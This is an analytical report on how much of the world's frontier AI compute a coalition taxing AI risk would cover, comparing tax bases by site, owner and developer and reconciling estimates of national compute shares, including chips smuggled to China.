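# How much of the world's frontier AI compute a taxing coalition would cover

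## What a tax on AI risk covers, and how activity leaks away from it

A risk tax on frontier AI charges the developers of the most capable AI models, or their suppliers, for the expected harm they impose on other people. The computing these models need can run almost anywhere with power and chips, so a tax in one country gives firms a reason to run it in another. Whether the tax reduces risk or only moves it depends on how much of the world's AI computing the taxing countries can reach, and on how much computing elsewhere expands to replace what the tax discourages.

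### AI compute and the H100-equivalent

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs. Google's and Amazon's own chips supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share. To train a model, thousands of chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. This can take more than 100 days for leading models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Running the finished model to answer users' queries is called inference. A single query needs little computing, but a popular model answers so many that, within months, inference can use more energy than training did.

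Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is nearly useless. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, starts the conversion from a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, as listed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. A chip with two and a half times the H100's rating counts as 2.5 H100e, whoever designed it. Analysts can then add up the chips held by a country, an owner or a coalition as a single number.

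The unit's weakness is that it uses rated speed. A working chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory and, during training, for results from other chips on the same job, so two stocks with the same H100e total can do different amounts of useful work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The error cancels out of an estimate of shares if every country owns the same mix of chips. But if newer chips account for most of the extra gain, a coalition with newer hardware than other countries holds a larger share of real capacity than its H100e total suggests.

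Stanford HAI puts the world stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, gives about 20 million for the chips sold by the end of that year. Stanford HAI took its data from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not independent, and they agree for most of the period. For the third quarter of 2025, both are between 16 and 17 million. They differ in the final quarter, when Stanford HAI's series grows by only half a million after growing by almost four million in the quarter before. The most likely reason is that some of the quarter's sales were still missing when Stanford HAI copied the data, which would make 20 million the better figure for chips sold.

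Sold chips are not yet running chips, however. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first revenue, though it later cut this to weeks, and Nvidia may book a sale before the data centre has received anything. Epoch AI puts the operational stock at the end of 2025 at roughly 16 million H100e if the delay is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. The choice moves any estimate of a coalition's share by a great deal. Suppose that someone has counted nine million H100e in working data centres inside a coalition (an invented figure):

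| World total used as the denominator | Million H100e | Coalition's apparent share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold by end-2025, Epoch AI | 20 | 45% |
| Last quarter of 2025, Stanford HAI | 17.1 | 53% |
| Operational, one-quarter delay, Epoch AI | 16 | 56% |
| Operational, two-quarter delay, Epoch AI | 12 | 75% |

Only the last two rows count chips the same way for the coalition and the world. Dividing the coalition's running chips by all chips sold worldwide understates its share, while counting chips on order inside the coalition against chips running worldwide overstates it.

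All of these totals are inferred from revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the total, and least confident in those for Amazon. The totals also go out of date quickly. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and growth in spending suggests it will double or triple again in 2026, which would bring cumulative sales to between 40 and 60 million H100e by the end of the year. Shares change more slowly, but they will shift if new chips go to different places from the old ones.

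### A charge for harm to others

The idea behind a risk tax goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets produce too much of an activity when other people bear part of its cost. Economists call this cost an externality. The remedy is a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, so that whoever decides how much of it to do takes its full cost into account.

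Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, examine which harms of AI fit this pattern, and they include catastrophic risk from loss of control over an AI system or misuse on the scale of a biological weapon. Developers gain from a more capable model, while the danger falls on society at large and later generations, and the price of a training run doesn't reflect it. Faivre and Cen concede that the probability and size of such harm are speculative, which leaves the right tax rate very uncertain. A government that wanted to act anyway would have to settle for a rough rate.

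A tax on AI risk would also need a measurable base, since tax offices can't measure risk directly. Faivre and Cen's tests for such a base are that records can verify it, that it is closely tied to the harmful activity, and that the taxpayer can reduce it. Compute is easy to verify because the chips are expensive physical objects, one Taiwanese manufacturer (TSMC) makes nearly all of the leading ones, and they sit in buildings with electricity meters. Developers can also choose to use less of it. Its link to harm is looser, but training the most capable models takes very large amounts of compute, and a charge on compute applies before the model exists. Faivre and Cen think this timing matters where harm is hard to undo, as with a powerful model that anyone can obtain without safeguards.

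Compute serves many purposes. The systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed are also large AI models, and Meta runs them on the same sort of GPU that trains its chatbots, so a flat charge per H100e would tax both alike. A government could restrict the tax to training runs above some size, but Faivre and Cen call such thresholds brittle, because firms will reorganise their work to stay just below the line. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) asks whether a GPU that renders a video game would count, or a phone that corrects spelling. He expects any definition to be either so narrow that firms avoid it by relabelling their work or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. I think most tax lawyers would say he exaggerates, since a minimum size for the data centre would exclude phones and laptops. His objection is stronger against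 attempts to tax some uses of a large data centre but not others.

 (The appeal to tax lawyers is a guess; no source here polled them.)

Albrecht also applies Pigou's principle to benefits. If computing brings benefits that its buyers do not capture, such as cheaper chips for everyone later on, the ideal policy could be a subsidy. He doubts that anyone can measure those benefits well enough to act on them, and the same doubt applies to the harms. This argument concerns the tax rate, and at any rate above zero, computing may move to places that don't charge the tax.

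To address the risks of large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxes on excess profits, which avoid having to define compute. They admit that such taxes do not price a particular harm. A tax that takes only profit above the normal return leaves a developer's next training run as attractive as before, so it can raise money from risky development without reducing it.

### Taxing the chips or taxing their use

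A compute tax can fall on the stock of chips or on their output. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat a tax on owning computing hardware as a tax on capital, like a levy on machinery. A charge on output, such as a fee per token (the small unit of text that a model reads and writes), works as a tax on consumption when the final customer pays it. They prefer the consumption tax while people remain the main consumers in the economy, because a tax on hardware discourages investment. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), compares a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

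They consider taxes that raise revenue and expressly set aside taxes that correct harms, which limits what the steel comparison can show. Lower investment is a drawback when a tax is meant to fund a government, but a risk tax is meant to discourage some of the activity it falls on.

Korinek and Lockwood's preferred design would also fail as a risk tax, because it would exempt business use, and training a model is business use. Faivre and Cen find the same gap in token taxes, which reach the customers of a finished model but miss most of the work of making it. A use-based risk tax would have to count chip-hours, including those a developer uses in its own data centres.

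Whether the tax falls on the stock of chips or on their use affects how firms avoid it. Under a tax on the stock, an owner owes the same amount whether the chips are busy or idle, but can avoid the tax by shipping them abroad or sending the next order to a foreign site. Under a tax on use, a developer can leave the chips where they are and run the job at an existing data centre abroad. Sending a job abroad takes very little time compared with building a new site, but it requires spare chips there.

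### Coverage and leakage

A taxing coalition is a group of countries that apply the same or a comparable risk tax. Its coverage is the share of the world total, on a stated measure, that the tax reaches. Leakage is the increase in untaxed activity that the tax causes outside the coalition, divided by the fall in activity it causes inside. If a coalition cuts its compute by 100 units and outsiders add 20, leakage is 20%, and the world total falls by 80. At 100% leakage, the tax would change only where computing happens.

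Leakage counts only changes caused by the tax, which is easy to overlook in a market that triples in a year. Suppose a coalition has 700 units of compute and outsiders have 300, so coverage is 70%. Without a tax, both would triple, to 2,100 and 900. With the tax, they reach 2,000 and 920. The coalition's compute has still almost tripled, but the tax has made it 100 units lower than it would have been and outsiders' compute 20 units higher, so leakage is 20%. An observer who blamed the tax for all 620 units of outside growth would overstate the leak by a factor of 31. Leakage has to be measured against what would have happened without the tax, which no one can observe directly.

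Leakage is a more serious problem for a risk tax than for most taxes on data centres. If a town taxes a data centre for straining its water supply and the operator leaves, the strain ends. But a catastrophe caused by an AI model can spread beyond the country where the model was trained, so computing that moves abroad can threaten the coalition as much as before, and perhaps more if the new host country supervises it less.

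Faivre and Cen discuss relocation mainly in connection with water and electricity. They expect taxes on data centres, such as the one Virginia has approved on data-centre electricity, to push computation towards American states or other countries with lower taxes, and they expect coordinated adoption to reduce this leakage. Taxes on consumption are harder to escape by moving, though they miss training. Faivre and Cen also point out that firms that stay and pay the tax may fall behind foreign competitors. If those competitors then add compute, that is leakage too. Shifting reported profits to a tax haven while the chips and the work stay put is not leakage, because it reduces government revenue without changing the amount of risky activity.

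Albrecht says more definitely that a compute tax in the United States alone would push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity and taxes are low. Neither he nor Faivre and Cen estimate how much would move. Judging a policy requires knowing the amount as well as the direction, because a tax with 10% leakage keeps nine-tenths of its effect on the world total, while one with 90% leakage keeps a tenth.

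Assessing a proposed coalition requires knowing how much compute it covers and how much coverage is enough. Measuring coverage is a matter of counting compute, once it is clear whose compute the tax reaches and whether to include all AI compute or only the part capable of training the most advanced models. How much coverage is enough depends on how readily chip supply and demand outside the coalition respond to price, and on how much leakage the coalition will accept.

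## Choosing what counts as covered: the site, the owner or the developer

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H100e of chips and rents all of them to a developer based in China. If a risk tax attaches to the data-centre site, Malaysia can collect it. If it attaches to the owner of the chips, the United States can, and if it attaches to the developer using them, China can. A coalition of the United States and its allies that includes neither Malaysia nor China therefore covers these chips only if it taxes owners.

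The choice of tax base can greatly change how much compute is covered. In a hypothetical world with 1,000 units of compute, coalition companies own and use 600 units inside the coalition. They also own 200 units abroad, and rent half of these to coalition developers and half to outsiders. The remaining 200 are abroad, and outsiders own and use them. Coverage is then 60% by site, 80% by owner and 70% by developer. Taxing by both site and owner would also cover 80%, because the 600 units inside the coalition count under both.

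### Counting by site

Counting by site assigns chips to the country where they are located. Its main advantage is that the count doesn't change when a company restructures or a tenant leaves.

Public data are limited, however. Epoch AI's register of large AI data centres lists their locations but covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. The rest is probably distributed differently, because the register excludes small sites and is probably less complete in countries where companies disclose little. A coalition's share of the compute in the register may therefore differ considerably from its share of the world's AI compute.

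Governments could fill some of the gap. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Both records would need careful interpretation. Import figures, for example, would include any chips that have since left Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) suggests that smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China.

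Power use shows what is still running, but converting megawatts into H100e requires knowing which chips draw the power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,453 watts of computing equipment for each H100, and 2,090 watts for each GB200, a newer Nvidia chip that counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt therefore runs about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s. Assuming the wrong chip would make the estimate wrong by up to three-quarters.

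### Hosting chips and owning them

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of cloud computing, examines how far the location of AI compute diverges from its ownership. For each country, it examines how much AI compute is on the country's territory, and the nationalities of the data centres' owners and the chip vendors. The study covers nine leading public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. Its unit of analysis is the cloud region, a cluster of large, interconnected data centres.

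ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a study found 225 regions, of which 132, spread across 33 countries, had AI chips. Of those countries, 24 had infrastructure for training AI. Because the nine companies in the study have at most nine home countries, foreign companies own every AI region it found in at least 24 of the 33 host countries (the match with the training figure is a coincidence). A coalition of such countries could host a fair amount of compute that none of its own companies own.

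The study can't supply a coverage percentage, though, because it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also covers only public clouds, which excludes the data centres Meta runs for itself. The study is better used to check where shares by site and by owner will differ, which happens when a country hosts cloud regions but has no large provider of its own.

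### Counting by owner

Data on owners are the most complete because they start from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates total AI chip sales and uses the same kinds of evidence to divide that total among companies. Hyperscalers own most of the stock, so a few well-documented companies determine much of a coalition's share. In the Malaysian example, the 10,000 H100e are counted under the American cloud company, wherever it has put them.

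The dataset assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, without strict legal or financial criteria, but a tax would need such criteria. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will have other investors as part-owners, and the American company in the example might hold its chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. A US tax would cover those chips only if the law treated them as the parent company's. Anyone estimating coverage by owner should state which ownership rule they assume.

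A larger problem is the category "Other", which holds a significant minority of the chips. It includes research laboratories, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and firms that buy chips for their own use. It also overlaps with sovereign AI, Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the United States support. Sovereign AI made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than states seem to own most of these projects. Because "Other" isn't broken down by nationality, coverage can only be given as a range. If coalition companies own 70% of the stock, Chinese companies 10% and "Other" 20% (again invented figures), coverage is between 70% and 90%.

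Chips smuggled into China are another source of error. Epoch AI's totals exclude them by default, though users can add a separate estimate. The default therefore overstates the share of compute that a coalition without China would cover.

### Counting by developer

Ownership data show little about the companies that train many of the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a count by owner assigns it to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the other companies that own it. Counting by developer instead assigns compute to whoever decides what to train. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates by developer for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Chips that Google rents to Anthropic count towards Anthropic's total and not Google DeepMind's, so they are not counted twice.

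All five developers in this dataset are American, so the Chinese developer in the example is missing. Its rented chips are also missing from the "China" category in the ownership data, which excludes compute rented abroad. The usage estimates can provide most of the American part of a coalition's total, but the world total must come from another source.

Estimates of each developer's compute are also less direct than sales figures. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute from the electrical capacity OpenAI has disclosed. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity for its own investors. For Google and Meta, any estimate must separate frontier AI from the systems that choose advertisements, and Epoch AI admits that the line between them is not clean.

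Deciding who counts as the user is also difficult when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, and excludes it for OpenAI, which does not. The choice may change either company's figure by around 10–25%. It matters much less for a coalition that includes the United States, because Microsoft and OpenAI are both American and the compute is covered whichever company it is assigned to. It would matter if only one of the two, the cloud company or the developer, were based in the coalition.

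### Renting chips over the internet

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that many developers rent large-scale compute because building a data centre costs so much upfront. The developer sends its code and data to the rented machines from its own office and gets the finished model back over the network, so no hardware crosses a border. In the example, Malaysian customs records and electricity meters would show an American data centre operating, but not the Chinese developer using it. The cloud company's customer file would identify the developer, unless the customer was an intermediary.

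For years, US export controls did not cover this kind of rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, advised in 2009 that providing computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

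BIS restricted the practice with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The summary of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes limits on foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it gives such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

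A chip's TPP is its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review. For any chip rated on 8-bit operations, dividing TPP by 15,832 gives H100e, so an analyst can compare export records with Epoch AI's figures. The 10,000 H100e in Malaysia have a total TPP of 158 million, 13 times the limit.

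American ownership would not exempt the site, because the rule has no exception for data centres that US companies operate, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Splitting the chips between buildings wouldn't help either, because the rule combines data centres that work as one network. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the company in the example has until mid-February 2027. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also claims that an older rule has always required a licence where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. If BIS is right, the company may already be in breach.

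The new records are the most useful change for measuring coverage. Chip sellers must now obtain evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. Advanced chips also now need a licence to go to Malaysia and four other countries, whatever their use. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if their supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. Together, these records could link sites, owners and developers. But they go to BIS or stay with the companies, so outside analysts will benefit only if BIS publishes totals.

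The records will also have gaps. The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, even when a Chinese developer rents them, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for the whole rule, since Congress has not passed the bill on remote access that BIS asked for. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

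The rule will also change some of what analysts are trying to measure. If BIS refuses the licence in the example and a developer from a coalition country takes over the chips, coverage by developer rises by 10,000 H100e, while coverage by site and by owner does not change. Estimates of Chinese use abroad that use data from before November 2026 may soon be too high.

### Choosing the world total

A coverage figure also needs a denominator, and three are reasonable. The broadest is all AI compute, which includes the 10,000 H100e in Malaysia whether the developer uses them to train a frontier model or to recommend videos. This denominator suits a tax on all AI chips, and the sales data make it the easiest to estimate.

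Counting only large sites leaves out much of the computing that could not support a frontier training run, but the result depends on the cut-off. If the Malaysian chips are all H100s, their computing equipment draws about 14.5 megawatts. That is above a cut-off of 10 megawatts, the size above which BIS told exporters in 2025 to look more closely at data centres, but far below one of 100 megawatts. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had over 600 megawatts in late 2025. The same cut-off has to apply to both the covered compute and the world total, and several smaller data centres that work as one network should count as one site.

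The narrowest total is the computing that goes into training runs above a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its line at 10^26 and adds later fine-tuning to the original run. These thresholds measure work done over time, whereas H100e measures capacity at one moment. The conversion is:

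operations = H100e × rated operations per second × share of rated speed achieved × seconds

An H100's rated speed is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Assuming the Malaysian chips achieve a third of that, they reach 10^25 operations in about 18 days and 10^26 in about 175. At a fifth, 10^26 takes 292 days. The 758 H100s that trigger the American remote-access rule would need more than six years to reach 10^26 at the faster rate, so that rule covers far smaller users than California's law does.

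A site with 10,000 H100e could complete a training run above either threshold within a year, but it would complete none if the developer used it only to answer queries. Runs above the thresholds vary greatly in size, so a coalition's share of the total operations in those runs is more informative than its share of the number of runs. Many developers do not publish how many operations they used to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate the total from the number of chips and the length of the run.

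| Tax base | Who taxes the Malaysian chips | Measure of coverage | Main public data | World total that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Malaysia | H100e on coalition territory | Epoch AI's register of large sites; national import and power records | Large sites, or all AI compute where country data exist |
| Owner | United States | H100e that companies with a coalition parent own | Epoch AI's ownership estimates | All AI compute |
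| Developer | China | H100e that coalition developers use, or operations in their training runs | Epoch AI's estimates for five American developers | Training runs above a legal threshold |

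## Estimating how much AI compute each country hosts

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI data centres, so analysts estimate each country's share of compute by listing the large sites they can find, following chips through customs records, or using chip makers' sales to work out who bought the chips. The United States has about 75% according to the site list and 72% according to customs records. The sales data don't show where American companies have put their chips. China's share is about 15% according to the site list, 10% according to customs records and 5% according to sales data. This difference matters when estimating how much compute a coalition without China would cover.

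### Listing the known clusters

The most widely quoted country shares of AI compute come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). It covers about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, found by searching company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of well-known AI models. Each system had to stand on one campus, use chips suited to AI training and, when it opened, have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, so a new site then needed about 2,000 similar chips to qualify.

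The United States hosted about 75% of the listed performance and China 15%. But Pilz and colleagues estimate that the register captures only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the true share depends mostly on chips that nobody has listed:

true share = c × share of listed compute + (1 − c) × share of unlisted compute

Here c is the fraction of world compute in the register. If c is 15%, the listed systems contribute only 11 percentage points to the American share. The United States would then have 62% of the world total if it hosted 60% of the unlisted compute, and 84% if it hosted 85%. The register therefore supports a figure of 75% only if the unlisted chips are distributed like the listed ones, which Pilz and colleagues believe is broadly the case.

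The register has known gaps that could make the American share too low or too high. It contains few of Google's own chips, because Google rarely says where it installs them. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so this omission probably makes the American share too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the register's data up to July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

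The register's shares are also out of date, because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A count from the start of that year covers about a third of the compute that companies had bought by the end of it.

### Following chips through customs

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a count based on customs records from around the world and data on domestic chip production, so it does not depend on finding the data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

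In principle, this kind of count takes a country's imports, subtracts its exports and adds its own production. It can include small sites and secretive owners that a register misses. Leaving out chips from before 2022 makes little difference, because newer chips make up most of the total compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the last twelve months of sales make up 60% of all compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the last two years make up 84%.

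Chips that leave a country without an export record are harder to account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. If the missing 50,000 or so went abroad unrecorded, an estimate based on customs data would overstate Megaspeed's remaining stock by about 58%.

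Customs forms also record dollars rather than H100e, and the price per H100e varies greatly. China spent almost $18 billion on the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export controls, and received about 220,000 H100e, at roughly $80,000 each. The $2.5 billion of servers in a smuggling case against employees of the server maker Supermicro held about 141,000 H100e, at roughly $18,000 each. Applying the Supermicro price to China's H20 imports would give an estimate more than four times the compute China received.

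### Starting from sales

The count by owner is based on estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue and estimated chip prices. For Google's chips, it uses spending that shows up in the earnings of Broadcom, Google's supplier.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had been falling. This figure includes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought, but excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

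The five American hyperscalers alone own over 70% of the world's AI compute, but that share can't be used to estimate how much the United States hosts, because these companies also have data centres in other countries. Chinese companies' share is a better estimate of how much China hosts, if most of their chips are in China.

### Reconciling the figures for China

Epoch AI puts all chips sold by the end of 2025 at 20 million H100e, and just over 5% of that is about 1.1 million. Smuggled chips are the first addition to this number, and Epoch AI estimates them from both the selling and buying sides.

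For its supply-side estimate, Epoch AI adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which come to about 280,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nine-tenths of that total. Epoch AI then adjusts it up for undetected smuggling, and down for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, which gives a median of 530,000 H100e. Epoch AI also makes an estimate from China's grey market, by multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each one handles and allowing for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

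Blending the two gives a median of 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. An estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, had a median of 452,000. The Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates are not fully independent, since both draw on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

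Smuggled chips do not increase the world total, because the manufacturers have already booked them as sales to somebody else. They only move from another category to China:

| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| With smuggling at the bottom of the interval | 1.4 | 7% |
| With median smuggling | 1.8 | 9% |
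| With smuggling at the top of the interval | 2.7 | 14% |

With the median estimate of smuggled chips included, the count by owner comes close to the 10% in the customs count. Smuggled chips should be added to that 10% only if the customs records don't already contain them. In its summary of the customs count, Epoch AI specifies that the 10% includes Chinese-made chips but does not mention smuggled ones.

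Trade between Malaysia and China suggests that trade records include at least some smuggled chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is what one would expect if smugglers hid the destination when the servers left Malaysia and declared them normally on arrival. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has less to hide. In that case, a count based on China's import records would include the chips, but one based on Malaysia's export records would miss them.

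At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the median smuggling estimate of 660,000. The true figure could be much lower, because some of the servers may not contain AI chips and smuggled hardware sells at a premium. Countries' trade records also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third port. Adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 could count the same chips twice.

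Recent supply to China also makes the 10% hard to explain without smuggling. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, on Epoch AI's estimate. If Nvidia makes about 60% of the world's new compute, Huawei adds less than 2.5%. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the United States approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. However, it also reports that many of the largest orders were marked "not shipped", and that Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips. With so little legal supply, China's legal share should have stayed near 5% or fallen. A customs count of 10% therefore probably includes a good deal of smuggled hardware, unless its conversion from dollars to compute overstates China's share.

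The best single estimate of China's share is 10%. Adding three points for smuggling would probably count many chips twice. If the customs count excluded all smuggled chips, the share would be about 13%, which is still within the table's range.

The register's 15% is harder to reconcile with the customs count. Both can be right for the same date only if the register captures Chinese systems about 1.4 times as completely as American ones, since (15/10) ÷ (75/72) = 1.44. That is unlikely if the Federal Reserve's staff are right about the gaps in the Chinese data. More plausibly, China's share has fallen since early 2025. The United States restricted the H20 that April, official Nvidia exports to China paused, and American companies kept buying at a record pace.

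China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the same Epoch AI ownership data in gigawatts, which raises China's share to around 11%. China's chips do less rated computing per watt, so they make up more of the world's power use than of its H100e. A tax on electricity would therefore give China a different weight than a tax on rated compute. Rated speed is also a poor guide to how well some of China's chips perform. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, but according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' queries because it moves data in and out of memory quickly.

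These figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that these rentals make up roughly a fifth of China's supply. The newsletter's April estimate was more than a third, and the introduction to its interview *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* gives two-fifths. If 10% of the world's compute is in China and rentals make up a fifth of what Chinese companies use, those companies use 12.5% of the world total (10 ÷ 0.8). If the share is two-fifths, they use nearly 17%.

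The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including about one million through foreign clouds, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. That leaves about 3.6 million inside the country, or 6% to 9% of the 40 to 60 million H100e that manufacturers may have sold by the end of the year. This share is a little below the customs count.

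A coalition that taxes compute by location should use China's hosted share. The rented chips are already in the totals for Malaysia and the other countries where they are located, so adding them to China's total would count them twice.

### The other 18%

The customs count puts 18% of the world's compute outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's explorer of chip imports estimates national shares from the same records and is the best starting point for a precise figure for one country. Other evidence gives only rough limits on these shares.

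An EU share of under 5% fits the cluster register. All countries other than the United States and China had about 10% of its listed performance between them, so the EU was below 5% if its members had less than half of that. This seems likely, since Epoch AI, which maintains the register, describes Germany and France as marginal. Under the customs count, the EU's share could be slightly above 5%. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach a combined share of around 11% by the end of the decade. If their share is still below 11% today, then Europe, including Britain, has at least 7 percentage points of the 18% outside the United States and China.

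Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada are harder to estimate separately. Pilz and colleagues put Britain and Japan in the same marginal group as Germany, and the public figures for Canada and South Korea are mostly announcements. An estimator can treat the four as one block and test how much the result changes with the block's assumed size.

Southeast Asia is probably more important than you would expect from its own AI industry. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that four of the world's top eight importers of AI chips were in the region: Singapore (third), Malaysia (fourth), Thailand (fifth) and Indonesia (eighth). He prefaced the ranking with "relative to the size of their economies", so it may not describe absolute amounts. It also counts chips that later went to China.

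The compute that Chinese tenants rent in Southeast Asia gives a rough minimum for the region's total. They rent one million H100e abroad, about 2% of the world total expected at the end of 2026, and ChinaTalk places much of it in Southeast Asia. Malaysia has many of these data centres and may host a large part of the region's compute, but its share is especially uncertain because of the diverted chips. If the figures for Malaysia or Singapore still include some of the 660,000 smuggled H100e, those countries host less than their import records suggest.

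### Planned sites and the Gulf

Some published rankings put the Gulf states far ahead of China. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million H100e, Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million, and China seventh with 400,000. Voronoi, a data graphics site, repeated the figures for the leading countries.

The ranking's figures can't be right. Its ten countries add up to 79 million H100e, but the whole world had just over 15 million, according to Epoch AI data released in January 2026 and reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. TRG Datacenters also credits the Emirates with only about 188,000 chips, which would make each chip worth 123 H100e, when even a GB200 is worth only about 2.5.

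The error almost certainly comes from counting planned sites. TRG Datacenters took its data from Epoch AI's register, which lists both announced and working projects and marks the status of each. Two planned sites in Abu Dhabi are rated at 4 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^21 operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 gives 20.2 million and 2.5 million H100e, or 22.7 million of the UAE's 23.1 million in the ranking. One planned site accounts for nearly all of South Korea's 5.1 million, and four account for nearly all of France's 2.4 million.

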